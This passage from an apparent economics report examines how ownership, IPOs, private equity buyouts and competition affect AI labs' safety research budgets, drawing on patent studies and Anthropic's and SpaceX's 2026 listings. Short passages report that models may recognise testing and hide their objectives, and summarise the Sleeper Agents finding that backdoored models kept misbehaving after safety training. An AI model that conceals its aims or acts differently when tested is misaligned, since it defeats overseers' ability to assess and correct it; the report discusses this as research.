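The other three arguments concern the people who run a company day to day. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), considered an employee who divides time between two tasks when the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task makes time spent on it pay better, so the employee spends less time on the other. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching what the test leaves out. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract can be a flat salary.

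A lab can count its revenue every day, but it is much harder to establish whether a model would deceive its users if it had the chance. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told prospective investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives. Executives whose wealth rises with sales would therefore have a reason to neglect safety even if the owners wanted more of it.

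Holmström and Milgrom also suggested a remedy: giving the hard-to-measure work to separate staff. A safety team with its own budget and flat salaries fits that advice, although whoever sets the team's budget still has to choose between the two kinds of work. The problem also comes from how the lab pays people, so a charity that rewarded its managers for revenue would have it too.

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) explains how managers can sacrifice future profit even when investors know they are doing it. Suppose investors expect every listed lab to add $10 million to this year's profit by cutting work that would have earned $15 million later. When a lab reports $100 million, they correctly infer an underlying profit of $90 million. If a manager refuses to make the cut, the lab reports $90 million, and investors, who cannot see the refusal, infer $80 million.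 The share price falls although the lab is better off. Managers who care about today's price therefore make the cut.

The trap works only if investors cannot see the cut to safety research. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research spending, although the company had separately published the share of its research computing power that went to safety in one sample week. Regular, comparable figures would let investors recognise a lab that had kept up its safety work, though they would still have to value that work.

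Even when managers hide nothing, owners may fund less safety research if it pays off later than capability research. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit five years away is worth 78% of its full value today (1/1.05⁵). At 30%, roughly the return a venture fund might seek from a risky young company, it is worth 27%. If capability research pays off at once and safety research in five years, the owner's φ is multiplied by these percentages. A φ of 0.4 falls to 0.31 at the lower rate and 0.11 at the higher one, which cuts the safety share from 13.8% to 8.9% and 1.1%, respectively.

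That calculation exaggerates the problem to the extent that capability research also takes years to pay off, because a high discount rate then lowers the present value of both kinds of research. A 30% rate also doesn't necessarily reflect impatience, since part of it covers the chance that the company will fail before the benefit arrives.

Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) examines how pay affects a researcher's choice between repeating a method that works fairly well and trying a new one that will probably fail but might turn out much better. Ordinary performance pay penalises early failure, so it favours the familiar method. Manso found that to encourage exploration, an employer should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for later success. An investor who releases money in instalments only if early targets are met does nearly the opposite.

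Attempts to read a model's aims from its internal workings may fail for years before they succeed, so they are vulnerable to impatient owners. Filtering out dangerous requests is more routine and shows results quickly. Ambitious capability projects are as vulnerable as ambitious safety projects, so Manso's argument is more useful for predicting which kind of safety research an impatient owner would cut than for predicting safety's overall share of research.

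### The commercial case for safety

Safety research can also make money for the lab that does it. In the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic called its safety efforts resource-intensive and said the returns were unclear, but predicted that the market would reward reliable and secure AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company aims to make AI companies compete on safety.

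Business customers are the most obvious source of such a reward. A bank that lets an AI agent move money has good reason to pay extra for one that stays within its instructions. Safety failures can make business customers lose trust in a lab and can lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If these effects raised φ from 0.2 to 0.5, the safety share in the model would rise from 3.8% to 20%.

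However, customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank gains little from research that stops somebody else from using the same model to design a pathogen. Arrow's problem with selling knowledge also applies, because customers who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one will not pay much more for the safe one. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each lab and check its safety practices (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). If customers trusted those checks, φ would rise.

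Sales also give a lab a reason to release models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter it covers. A safety test that delays a release by two months therefore takes up a large part of the period in which the model earns most of its money.

The lab itself bears some of the cost of an accident. Anthropic told investors that it might have to withdraw or retrain models at significant expense if problems appeared after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also said people could sue it over harm its models cause. Warning investors gives limited protection. In the Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential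 $2trn IPO?*, the securities-law expert John Coffee says approved disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud after a disaster, but product liability is a separate matter.

Liability works well for accidents whose damage a lab can pay for. If a model from a lab worth $1 trillion causes $1 billion of damage and the courts make the lab pay in full, the owners bear the whole cost, so they have the full financial incentive to prevent it. If the model causes $10 trillion of damage, the owners can lose only their $1 trillion, so they bear at most a tenth of the cost. For research that prevents damage on that scale, φ from liability alone cannot exceed 0.1, which gives a safety share of 1%.

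Insurance does not close that gap. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. However, the owners of an uninsured lab keep their motive to prevent such an incident, up to the value of their shares, whereas insurance could weaken it, as Arrow observed of fire insurance and the motive to prevent fires.

A reputation for safety may also help a lab hire. In an essay discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that rivals then took an interest in those practices, though he has an obvious interest in making this claim. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If, to use an invented figure, its reputation let it pay each of them $100,000 a year less than a rival would have to, it would save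 $530 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of safety research. The benefit also depends on what recruits can observe, so a lab could gain more from well-known safety papers than from careful internal work.

### Investors who own many companies

An investor with shares in thousands of companies bears some of the harm that any one of them causes. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down banks and hospitals, a pension fund may lose more on those holdings than it gained from the lab. Madison Condon similarly argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that large diversified funds can gain financially when an oil company cuts its emissions, even if the oil company loses. In the model, φ would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 if a fund that bears a quarter of the harm outside the lab could set the budget.

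At most leading labs, a diversified fund could not decide how much safety research to fund, because founders or a nonprofit hold the deciding votes. Such a fund also gains from fast progress in AI. AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026 by the time of Anthropic's filing, according to The New Republic, and many other companies in the index hope to cut costs with AI. A fund that weighs all its holdings therefore has more reason to want capability research as well as safety research. The value of its portfolio also leaves out deaths and other losses that don't affect share prices. No study has measured the net effect of these pressures at an AI lab.

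### Safety experiments that need capital

Investors' money can increase safety research without changing φ. If a lab's budget doubles from 100 to 200 units and φ stays at 0.2, the safety share is still 3.8%, but safety spending rises from 3.8 to 7.7 units, so the lab can now afford an experiment that costs 5 units.

Some safety experiments need large models. In 2023 Anthropic argued that leading on safety required building advanced models, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment the company was planning. Researchers would train a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard training removed the deception. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, reported results from this line of work. It found that models trained to misbehave when a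 particular cue appeared still did so after safety training, and that the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. A lab that could afford only small models might have concluded that the danger was minor.

The same capital pays for capability research, which in this example rises from 96 to 192 units. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. If the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, the larger budget could leave the public worse off even though safety research has doubled. The extra money helps if the danger comes mainly from a few technical problems that a fixed amount of research would solve.

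### Competition as the rival explanation

Whoever owns a lab, it may underfund safety because its rivals would otherwise overtake it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that labs have some profit motive for safety if customers or regulators demand it, but that fierce competition can distort the balance of costs and benefits. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but lose customers if it slows down alone.

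The model can include this pressure. Suppose a lab that falls behind loses so many customers that each unit of capability research is worth twice as much to it as before. The lab now maximises 4√c + 2φ√s, and its safety share is φ²/(4 + φ²). At φ = 0.4 that share is 3.8%, the same as for a lab with φ = 0.2 and no such pressure. An outsider who saw only the 3.8% could not tell whether the lab had a more public-spirited owner and faced this pressure, or had a more selfish owner and did not.

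Competition can also lead labs to fund more safety research if customers choose between labs on safety. Amodei hopes for this when he writes of a "race to the top", but he also warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. The outcome depends largely on how well customers can judge safety.

In its prospectus, Anthropic treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if its rivals do too. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar limits, according to Yeni Şafak. It had taken much the same position in June 2026, suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism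 Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Wang and Soni report that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for slower progress in September, which is consistent with this position.

A prospectus is weak evidence of motive, because companies write it to attract investors and protect themselves in court. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look like a normal company.

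The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, labs with very different owners, joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Business Times. One would expect them to agree if competition mattered more than ownership. But a slowdown that binds every lab can also suit profit-seeking owners, because it spares each lab the expense of keeping up. The investor Brad Gerstner, whose firm co-led Anthropic's latest private funding round, backed Amodei after the call, the Hindustan Times reports. Lab leaders and investors also give up little by supporting a joint slowdown while nobody has agreed to one.

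Ownership and competition are also hard to separate because investors fund the competition. A lab with a patient owner and no sales targets could choose to fall behind, but many founders would refuse even without investors, because they believe that whoever leads will shape how the technology develops. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power.

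An enforceable limit on capability research at every leading lab would help show whether competition or ownership is the main cause of low safety spending, because it would ease competition without changing the owners. If competition is the main cause, the share each lab spends on safety should rise by a similar proportion at all the labs, and the shares should end up close together. If ownership is the main cause, the shares should change little, and labs whose owners care only about profit should stay well below the others.

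Competition and ownership may both be at work. In the model, a lab with φ = 0.2 and a lab with φ = 0.4 spend 1.0% and 3.8% on safety when each is in a race that doubles the value of capability research. If the limit removes the pressure of the race, those shares rise to 3.8% and 13.8%. The rise at each lab measures the effect of competition, and the remaining gap between them measures the effect of the owners, provided the labs are otherwise alike and count safety research in the same way.

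Nobody has been able to run this test. Felstead points out that competition law may deter labs from cooperating on safety even where it would be legal, and Amodei has asked the American government for a waiver. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. For now, the best evidence on ownership comes from other industries, where thousands of companies have changed owners while their competitors carried on much as before.

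## What happens to research when a company sells shares to the public

Two leading labs went public in 2026: xAI in June, as part of SpaceX, and Anthropic in November. The most careful study of how going public affects research, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015), covers companies that tried to list between 1985 and 2003. It found that going public reduced citations to a company's patents by about 40% but did not change the number of patents.

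Economists had reason to expect research to either rise or fall after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. An IPO brings in money for research that banks seldom finance, because a failed experiment leaves them nothing to seize. But it also exposes managers to a daily share price and lets inventors turn their shares into cash.

### How Bernstein isolated the effect of listing

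Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, so Bernstein's 2011 working paper compares companies at the same stage. All had filed for an IPO, which 1,488 completed and 323 withdrew. In the three years before filing, patents from the companies that completed their IPOs drew 89% more citations than comparable patents, and patents from those that withdrew drew 80% more, a difference small enough to be chance. The two groups were also similar in size, age and research spending. Bernstein followed their patents for five years after the filing, including those of companies that were acquired during that time.

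Comparing the two groups directly would still mislead if companies with poor prospects were more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used a cause of withdrawal that had nothing to do with research, movements in the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies. In the two months after filing, while companies were marketing their shares to investors, the index rose 3% on average for those that completed the sale and fell 6% for those that withdrew. Companies could not simply wait for a recovery, because a filing eventually lapses and a company cannot raise money privately while its filing is pending.

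The working paper explains the method with an example, to which this report adds numbers. Equal numbers of strong, middling and weak companies file to go public. If they stayed private, their later patents would score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 respectively, where 1.0 is the average for comparable patents. Listing lowers any company's score by 0.5. Strong companies always list, weak ones never do, and middling ones list only if the market rises.

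| Company | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 1.5 | Lists, scores 1.5 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 1.0 | Stays private, scores 1.5 |
| Weak | Stays private, scores 1.0 | Stays private, scores 1.0 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.33 |

If rises and falls are equally likely, the listed companies average 1.33 and the private ones 1.17, so listing appears to improve research. The correct comparison is between the two columns. Companies that faced a rising market score 0.17 lower than those that faced a falling one. The market changed the decision of only a third of companies, so listing lowers the score of that third by 0.17 ÷ ⅓, or about 0.5.

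The market's movement is a valid instrumental variable only if it affects later research solely through the decision to list. But a rising market might also signal good years ahead for a technology. Bernstein therefore scored each patent against others from the same year and technical field, which such a boom would lift equally. Companies that faced a falling market after filing also looked much like others that filed in the same year. If the market affected research in some other way, market swings after a company had decided whether to list should also have been related to its later patents, but they were not.

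These checks cannot rule out every other way the market could affect the result. If a falling market also reduced venture funding, the true harm from listing would be greater than 40%. If a rising market made it easier for rivals to hire away inventors from every company that filed, listed or not, the 40% estimate would be too high.

Companies that withdrew their offerings got neither the money nor the listing, so Bernstein's study measures the combined effect of the two. Leading AI labs have raised tens of billions of dollars privately, so a listing would change their finances less than it did for the companies in the study.

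### Less important patents, departing inventors and bought-in technology

A 40% fall is large, but the listing companies' patents averaged a score of 1.89 before filing, so it would leave them at about 1.13, still slightly better than comparable patents. Because the number of patents held steady, Bernstein concludes that listed companies moved towards more conventional projects. The 2011 draft had put the decline at 50%.

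Part of the change came from inventors leaving. Andrews (2013), in an account of the study for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors at companies that went public were about 18% more likely to leave. If 20 of a company's 100 inventors would have left anyway, about four more would leave. The larger change was among the inventors who stayed, whose patents fell in quality by 48%.

Newly listed companies made up some of the loss by hiring and by buying other companies. Almost a third of their patents over the five years after the IPO came from acquisitions, and these were of higher quality than the patents the companies produced themselves.

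Bernstein considers several explanations. Managers may fear that a failed project will lower the share price and cause them to lose their jobs, or invite a takeover. Inventors may lose motivation because they are rich or own a smaller part of what they invent next. Or the company may have reached the point where it is profitable to sell what it has already invented, and now has the capital to do so.

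To test the first explanation, Bernstein looked at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board, and so was harder to remove. Research quality fell less at these companies, and fewer inventors left. That fits the idea that managers under pressure choose safer projects, since who chairs the board should make little direct difference to an inventor's wealth. But companies that choose to give one person both jobs may differ in other ways, and Bernstein could not rule out the explanation based on inventors' motivation.

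Products show a similar pattern to patents. In *Going Public* (2015), Simone Wies and Christine Moorman predicted that companies would innovate more after listing but produce fewer breakthroughs, and data on consumer goods supported this prediction.

None of this shows that society loses when companies go public. Bernstein notes in *IPOs and Innovation* that the study covers only what happens after a listing. The prospect of an IPO may persuade people to start and fund research companies, and an inventor who leaves may do better work elsewhere. Similarly, the public could benefit if a safety researcher left a newly listed lab for a university or a government institute, even if the lab lost out.

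### Why listed companies might avoid novel projects, and why they report more research

Bernstein's findings match a theory that Daniel Ferreira, Gustavo Manso and André Silva published in *Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private* (2014). They argue that because outsiders see less of what happens inside a private company, its owners can sell out quietly when a project goes badly, and so lose less when it fails. At a listed company, the share price reacts quickly to news, which rewards insiders for choosing conventional projects that succeed early.

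Suppose a founder must choose between a conventional project worth $120 million and a novel one with an even chance of being worth $200 million or $20 million. If the company is private and the novel project fails, the founder may be able to sell for $60 million, because buyers cannot see the failure and know that some owners sell only because they need cash. The novel project is then worth an average of $130 million to the founder, who chooses it. If the company is listed, its price falls to $20 million when the failure becomes public. The novel project is then worth an average of only $110 million, so the founder chooses the conventional one.

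In this example, the private founder's choice is worse for everyone combined, because the novel project is worth only $110 million on average and buyers bear part of the loss. A decline in novelty after a company goes public can therefore be an improvement. It is more likely to be a loss if the novel work greatly benefits people outside the company, as some safety research does.

Driver, Kolasinski and Stanfield (2020), in *R&D or R vs. D?*, found that listed companies did more exploratory research than private ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the theory described most companies. They used a mandatory US government survey from 2009 to 2015 that asks separately about research, the pursuit of new knowledge, and development, the use of that knowledge in new or better products. Companies that did more research than others of similar size in the same industry and year were more likely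 to be listed, as were companies that did more development.

The survey has an advantage over patents because it counts work that companies keep secret. But the relation between research and listing was weak once the economists accounted for patents, laboratory spending and other differences. Their figures imply that doubling a company's research spending raised its chance of being listed by about 0.09 percentage points, in a sample where roughly 7% of companies were listed.

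To see whether listing itself changed research, Driver and colleagues followed companies that changed owners. They found no clear change in research or development at those that went public, and concluded that innovative companies probably choose to list. This is limited evidence against Bernstein because, by the paper's own figures, only about 70 companies in the sample moved from ordinary private ownership to the stock market. Their research spending fell by an estimated third, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly three quarters to a rise of more than half. The paper also compares only the year before a listing with the year after, whereas Bernstein followed companies for five years.

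The two studies can both be right. A company may go public because it does a lot of research, then keep spending as much as before but get less original results. The survey would then show a high research budget, while the company's patents would receive fewer citations. Similarly, an AI lab could keep its safety budget the same but move money from attempts to work out a model's aims to routine filtering of dangerous requests, and a figure for total safety spending would not show the change.

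### Large funds, activists and earnings forecasts

Once a company has listed, its research may depend on who buys the shares. In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2013), Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales examined about 800 listed American companies. A company had roughly 7% more patents, weighted by citations, if 10 percentage points more of its shares were held by institutional shareholders, which are organisations such as pension funds and mutual funds that invest other people's money.

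Funds may simply prefer innovative companies. To address this, the economists looked at companies joining the S&P 500 index, whose shares many funds must then buy, and still found the relation. This test would be misleading if joining the index helped research in some other way, for instance by making a company better known to scientists looking for work.

Aghion and colleagues think large shareholders help because they find out why profits fell. Managers are then less likely to lose their jobs when a risky project fails through bad luck, so they are more willing to try one. They support this with the finding that boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after a fall in profits when institutions held more of the shares. To offer the same protection to a manager who spends heavily on safety research, a fund would need to understand that research, which is hard when labs themselves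 have trouble measuring whether the work succeeds.

Activist hedge funds put more direct pressure on managers. They buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes, such as selling a division or replacing directors. *How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?* (2018), by Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Song Ma and Xuan Tian, compares the funds' targets with similar companies. In the five years after a fund targeted them, the companies spent less on research and development but produced roughly 15% more patents, and those patents drew more citations. The companies concentrated on their main fields and sold patents outside them. Both the inventors who stayed and those who left became more productive.

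To check whether activists were merely good at spotting companies that were about to improve, the economists looked at funds that already held shares as passive investors and then announced that they would seek changes. Research improved after the announcement, which is hard to explain by skill in picking shares. The study suggests that some corporate research is wasteful and that owners can push managers to cut it. The result is less reassuring for safety research, because an activist who wants a lab to concentrate on its main business might well want to cut research that brings in no revenue, and patent data would not show the loss.

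The closest evidence on safety comes from workplace injuries. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched injury records from American workplaces with the profit forecasts that stock analysts publish. Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat the forecast than when it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. When companies met or just beat the forecast, their employees also had heavier workloads, and the companies made unusual cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone.

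Some managers who were slightly short of the target probably saved money or sped up work at the expense of safety. If the explanation were instead that busy companies have both better profits and more accidents, companies that beat the forecast comfortably would have had the most injuries, and they did not. The relation was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more, so the managers seem to have responded to what an injury would cost them.

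At an AI lab, a manager about to miss an earnings forecast could postpone safety testing, the kind of hidden cut that Stein's model describes. The analogy has limits. The study compares listed companies with one another, so it does not show that private companies are safer. Protecting workers is also a routine task with known methods, and a three-month delay may do less harm to a long research project than to machine maintenance.

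### Anthropic and SpaceX after their listings

At Anthropic, the most visible of the changes Bernstein describes is sudden staff wealth. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. The money is unevenly spread, with about 2,800 employees holding more than $10 million and nearly 600 holding more than $100 million, according to estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

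Employees who joined early have the most valuable stakes, and many of them are researchers and engineers. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million after working long enough for the options to vest.

Before the listing, the expected gain from their shares kept employees at Anthropic. In Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, the founder of Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, said very few employees had left because they knew what leaving would cost them. That reason to stay weakens as shares vest and staff can sell them. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, instead of waiting the usual three to six months.

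The change is less abrupt than it was at Bernstein's companies, because Anthropic bought back shares from staff before it listed. Anthropic has also tried to hire people who care about more than money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, though candidates can guess which answer the company wants. Amodei has expressed concern that so much money could make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission.

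Departures could even increase safety research elsewhere. Mint reports that for employees hired before 17 May 2024, Anthropic matches shares pledged to charity three for one, up to half their vested shares. If one of these employees pledges $10 million in shares, charities stand to receive $40 million, some of which could pay for safety research.

Founder control weakens the market pressure that Bernstein thinks makes managers cautious. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its structure could make an unwanted takeover or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Some protection would remain after the founders' special share is gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups that serve three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about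 a third of it in any one year.

Bernstein's measure treats chief executives as more secure if they also chair their boards. Amodei does not chair Anthropic's board; his sister Daniela does, according to the Financial Express. The measure would therefore place Anthropic among the companies whose managers are more exposed to investors, although its founders are far better protected than most chief executives who chair their boards.

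Investors can still sell their shares, and expectations are high. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz called poor growth by the company's standards. Analysts will now compare each quarter's results with published forecasts, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries in that setting. Founders who cannot be outvoted have less to fear from a missed forecast, though a lower share price would still cost them and their staff money.

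Anthropic may also have attracted unusually patient shareholders. The American Marketing Association's *Innovation Imprinting* (2022) reports that some companies avoid the usual slump because they commit to innovation before they list, which attracts investors who tolerate short-term swings in results. Anthropic's prospectus warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reported, so investors who disliked that could stay away. Many still bought, and the shares rose 17% above the offer price on the first day. Some buyers may share the company's aims, while others may doubt that it will ever sacrifice much.

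The listing made acquisitions easier for Anthropic. Mint reports that the IPO added $81 billion to its reserves. Anthropic can also now pay for acquisitions with publicly priced shares. If it follows the pattern Bernstein found, it will buy more of its new ideas from start-ups and produce fewer itself.

SpaceX's listing provides even less evidence about research at xAI. SpaceX absorbed the lab only months before going public, so a change in xAI's research could come from the new parent or from the new shareholders. The capital spending SpaceX reported for its AI segment in 2025 predates both events and does not separate safety research from capability research. No later disclosure that does so has come to light. Musk holds a larger share of the votes than Anthropic's founders, so he is even better protected from shareholders. The listing made millionaires of about 4,400 of SpaceX's 22,000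 employees, or 20%, compared with 96% at Anthropic.

A few weeks of trading cannot show how either listing affected research. Bernstein followed each company for five years and counted citations to each patent for three years after the year it was granted. The same measurement for Anthropic would run until 2034. Departures of senior researchers would show up sooner, but even those would need a comparison with what would have happened without the IPO.

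Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which also filed for an IPO in 2026 but then delayed it, may not show how going public affects safety research. The companies in Bernstein's study that withdrew their IPOs did so partly because of two months of stock prices, which had nothing to do with their research. Altman, however, attributed OpenAI's delay to safety concerns. If OpenAI now does more safety research than Anthropic, those concerns may be the reason, rather than the delay itself.

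## What private equity buyouts do to research and to safety

When a private equity firm buys a listed company, it usually takes the company off the stock market. If share prices and quarterly forecasts make research more conventional, as Bernstein's results suggest, a buyout might reverse that effect. But the firm pays largely with borrowed money, which puts a different pressure on the company. Patent studies have found conflicting overall effects on research. On safety, economists have found fewer workplace injuries after buyouts but more deaths in nursing homes.

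### How a leveraged buyout changes a company

Suppose a private equity firm buys a company for $1 billion, using $300 million from its fund and $700 million in loans that the company must repay. If the firm sells the company five years later for $1.3 billion, and the company still owes the $700 million, the fund receives $600 million and doubles its money. A buyer paying entirely in cash would gain 30%. If the company sells for only $800 million, the fund loses two thirds of its money, while the cash buyer would lose a fifth.

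The company owes interest every year, however well it does. At 8%, the loans in this example cost $56 million a year, more than half of a $100 million operating cash flow. Ayash and Egan (2019), in *The Effect of U.S. Public-to-Private Leveraged Buyouts on Innovation*, found that American companies reinvested 49% of their operating cash flow before a buyout and 18% in the two years after it. Debt payments absorbed the difference and most of the money that had gone to dividends and taxes.

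Heavy debt can also make owners turn down good projects, a problem called debt overhang that the economist Stewart Myers described in 1977. If a company is worth $650 million and owes $700 million, its shares would be worth nothing in a sale. A research project that costs the owner $20 million and adds $40 million to the company's value would benefit only the lenders, so the owner has no financial reason to pay for it.

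A buyout also concentrates control. One firm, or a small group of firms, replaces thousands of shareholders, appoints the board and usually gives managers a large stake in the eventual sale. Private equity funds typically last ten years, and the companies that Ayash and Egan studied stayed in private equity hands for about eight years on average. Research that pays off after the fund sells the company benefits the fund only if the buyer sees its promise and will pay for it.

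The economist Michael Jensen predicted in 1989 that companies with this structure would outperform listed ones. He expected owners with full control to stop managers from wasting money and to invest for the long run because they would not have to show the stock market steadily rising profits. Critics expected the debt and the planned sale to have the opposite effect.

### Patents after buyouts

In *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment*, Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg (2010) studied the patents of 472 companies that went through private equity buyouts between 1986 and 2005. Patents applied for after the year of the buyout drew an average of 2.49 citations over roughly their first three years, 25% more than the 1.99 for earlier patents. Because citations were becoming more common in general, the economists also compared each patent with others from the same year and technical field. The companies'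 patents drew about as many citations as comparable patents before the buyout, and an average of 0.76 more afterwards.

Citations per patent rose from 2.10 to 3.27 in the fields where each company already did most of its patenting, and stayed at about 1.7 in other fields. The companies' patents also became more concentrated in a few fields. The number of patents did not clearly change, and neither did the range of technologies they drew on and influenced, which economists use as a rough sign of fundamental research.

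Companies with many patents weigh heavily in these averages. When Lerner and colleagues compared each company only with itself, the gain was smaller. Their figures imply a rise of about 13% from the three years before the buyout to the third to fifth years after it. They could not rule out that private equity firms had picked companies that were about to improve, but they thought this unlikely because most of the companies were in older industries such as machinery and car parts, and the gain came two or three years after the deal.

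*The Impact of Private Equity on Firms' Patenting Activity* (Amess, Stiebale and Wright, 2015) compared 407 British companies that private equity firms bought between 1998 and 2005 with companies they did not buy that were similar in size, age, profitability, debt and earlier patents. Three years after a buyout, a company's stock of patents, weighted by citations, was 6% higher than the comparison implied it would have been without the buyout. The gain was 14% for companies that were already privately held. No other type of deal produced a clear gain, and there was weak evidence that patenting fell after purchases of listed companies and of divisions of larger companies.

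Ayash and Egan looked only at listed companies that private equity firms took private with debt. They matched 92 American companies, bought between 1980 and 2006, with listed companies in the same industry that held a similar number of patents. After a buyout, the net flow of patents into a company's portfolio fell by a third. The company received 23% fewer new patents and bought 7% fewer from others. About one in five of the companies that held patents sold some in the year of the buyout, and these companies sold 45% of their portfolios on average.

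Some of this fall may have happened because companies patented less of the same research, since pursuing an American patent application costs $20,000 to $50,000. Ayash and Egan found no significant change in research spending, though companies in their larger sample of buyouts reported research spending in only 17% of the years covered.

*Public-to-Private Buyouts and Innovation* (Cumming, Peter and Tarsalewska, 2020) reports the most negative results. It covers 307 listed companies in 21 countries that new owners took private between 1997 and 2011. These companies produced 17% fewer patents in the second year after the deal, and 22% fewer in the third, than similar companies that stayed listed. Citations fell by 22% to 33% over the same two years.

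Cumming and colleagues also counted what they call radical patents, those that cite scientific papers or other sources besides patents. These fell by roughly 10% in the second year and 15% in the third, although this part of the study had no comparison group. The companies employed fewer inventors, and each remaining inventor produced fewer patents. If the new owners had only removed unproductive researchers, patents per inventor should have risen.

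### Why the patent studies disagree

The studies differ greatly in how many of their deals took a listed company private.

| Study | Share of deals that took a listed company private | Effect on the number of patents | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner and colleagues | About 13% | No clear change | Up 25% per patent |
| Amess and colleagues | About 9% | Slightly up | Citation-weighted patent stock up 6% |
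| Ayash and Egan | All | New patents down 23% | No clear change |
| Cumming and colleagues | All | Down 17% to 22% | Down 22% to 33% in total |

An average over many types of deal can hide a decline in one of them. Only 37 of the 407 British deals involved a listed company. If those 37 companies had lost 22% of their patents and the other 370 had gained 9%, the average would still have been a 6% gain.

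The type of deal matters partly because it determines whether a company gains or loses access to money. A small private company cannot sell shares to the public, and banks hesitate to lend for research. A private equity firm can invest directly, and its supervision can reassure lenders. Amess and colleagues found that the gains at private companies were larger in industries that rely heavily on outside finance and among companies with weaker credit scores, which is consistent with buyouts easing a shortage of money. A listed company can already raise money from the public, so a buyout may bring it little except debt. Ayash and Egan argue that deals between private owners often involve little debt and are closer to growth investments.

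The evidence on debt is mixed. Cumming and colleagues found that patenting fell more where borrowing had become cheaper since the deal, leaving the company with expensive loans while its competitors could borrow for less. But they measured borrowing costs with general corporate bond yields, not the interest rates on each company's own loans. Amess and colleagues found no significant relation between a company's debt after the buyout and its patents. In the international sample, patenting declined when outside investors bought the company but not when its own managers did, though there were too few management buyouts to show that they are harmless.

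The measured effect of buyouts on patenting also depends on what the companies are compared with. Ayash and Egan found that buyout companies held about as many patents five years after the deal as five years before it, while the portfolios of similar companies kept growing.

They also attribute the rise in citations that Lerner and colleagues reported to a general increase in citations over time. That doesn't fully explain the rise, because Lerner and colleagues compared each patent with others from the same year and field. The different mix of deals may explain more of the difference between the studies' findings. The period may also matter, since Cumming and colleagues found a decline mainly after 2006, when the other two samples of deals had ended or were about to end.

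The firmest result is that companies patent less after a debt-financed buyout takes them private. Two studies with different samples found this, and the British evidence weakly supports it. Going private therefore does not seem to be enough to revive research if the company takes on heavy debt in the process. These studies cannot show what would happen to a company that went private without the debt.

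### Fewer injuries at work

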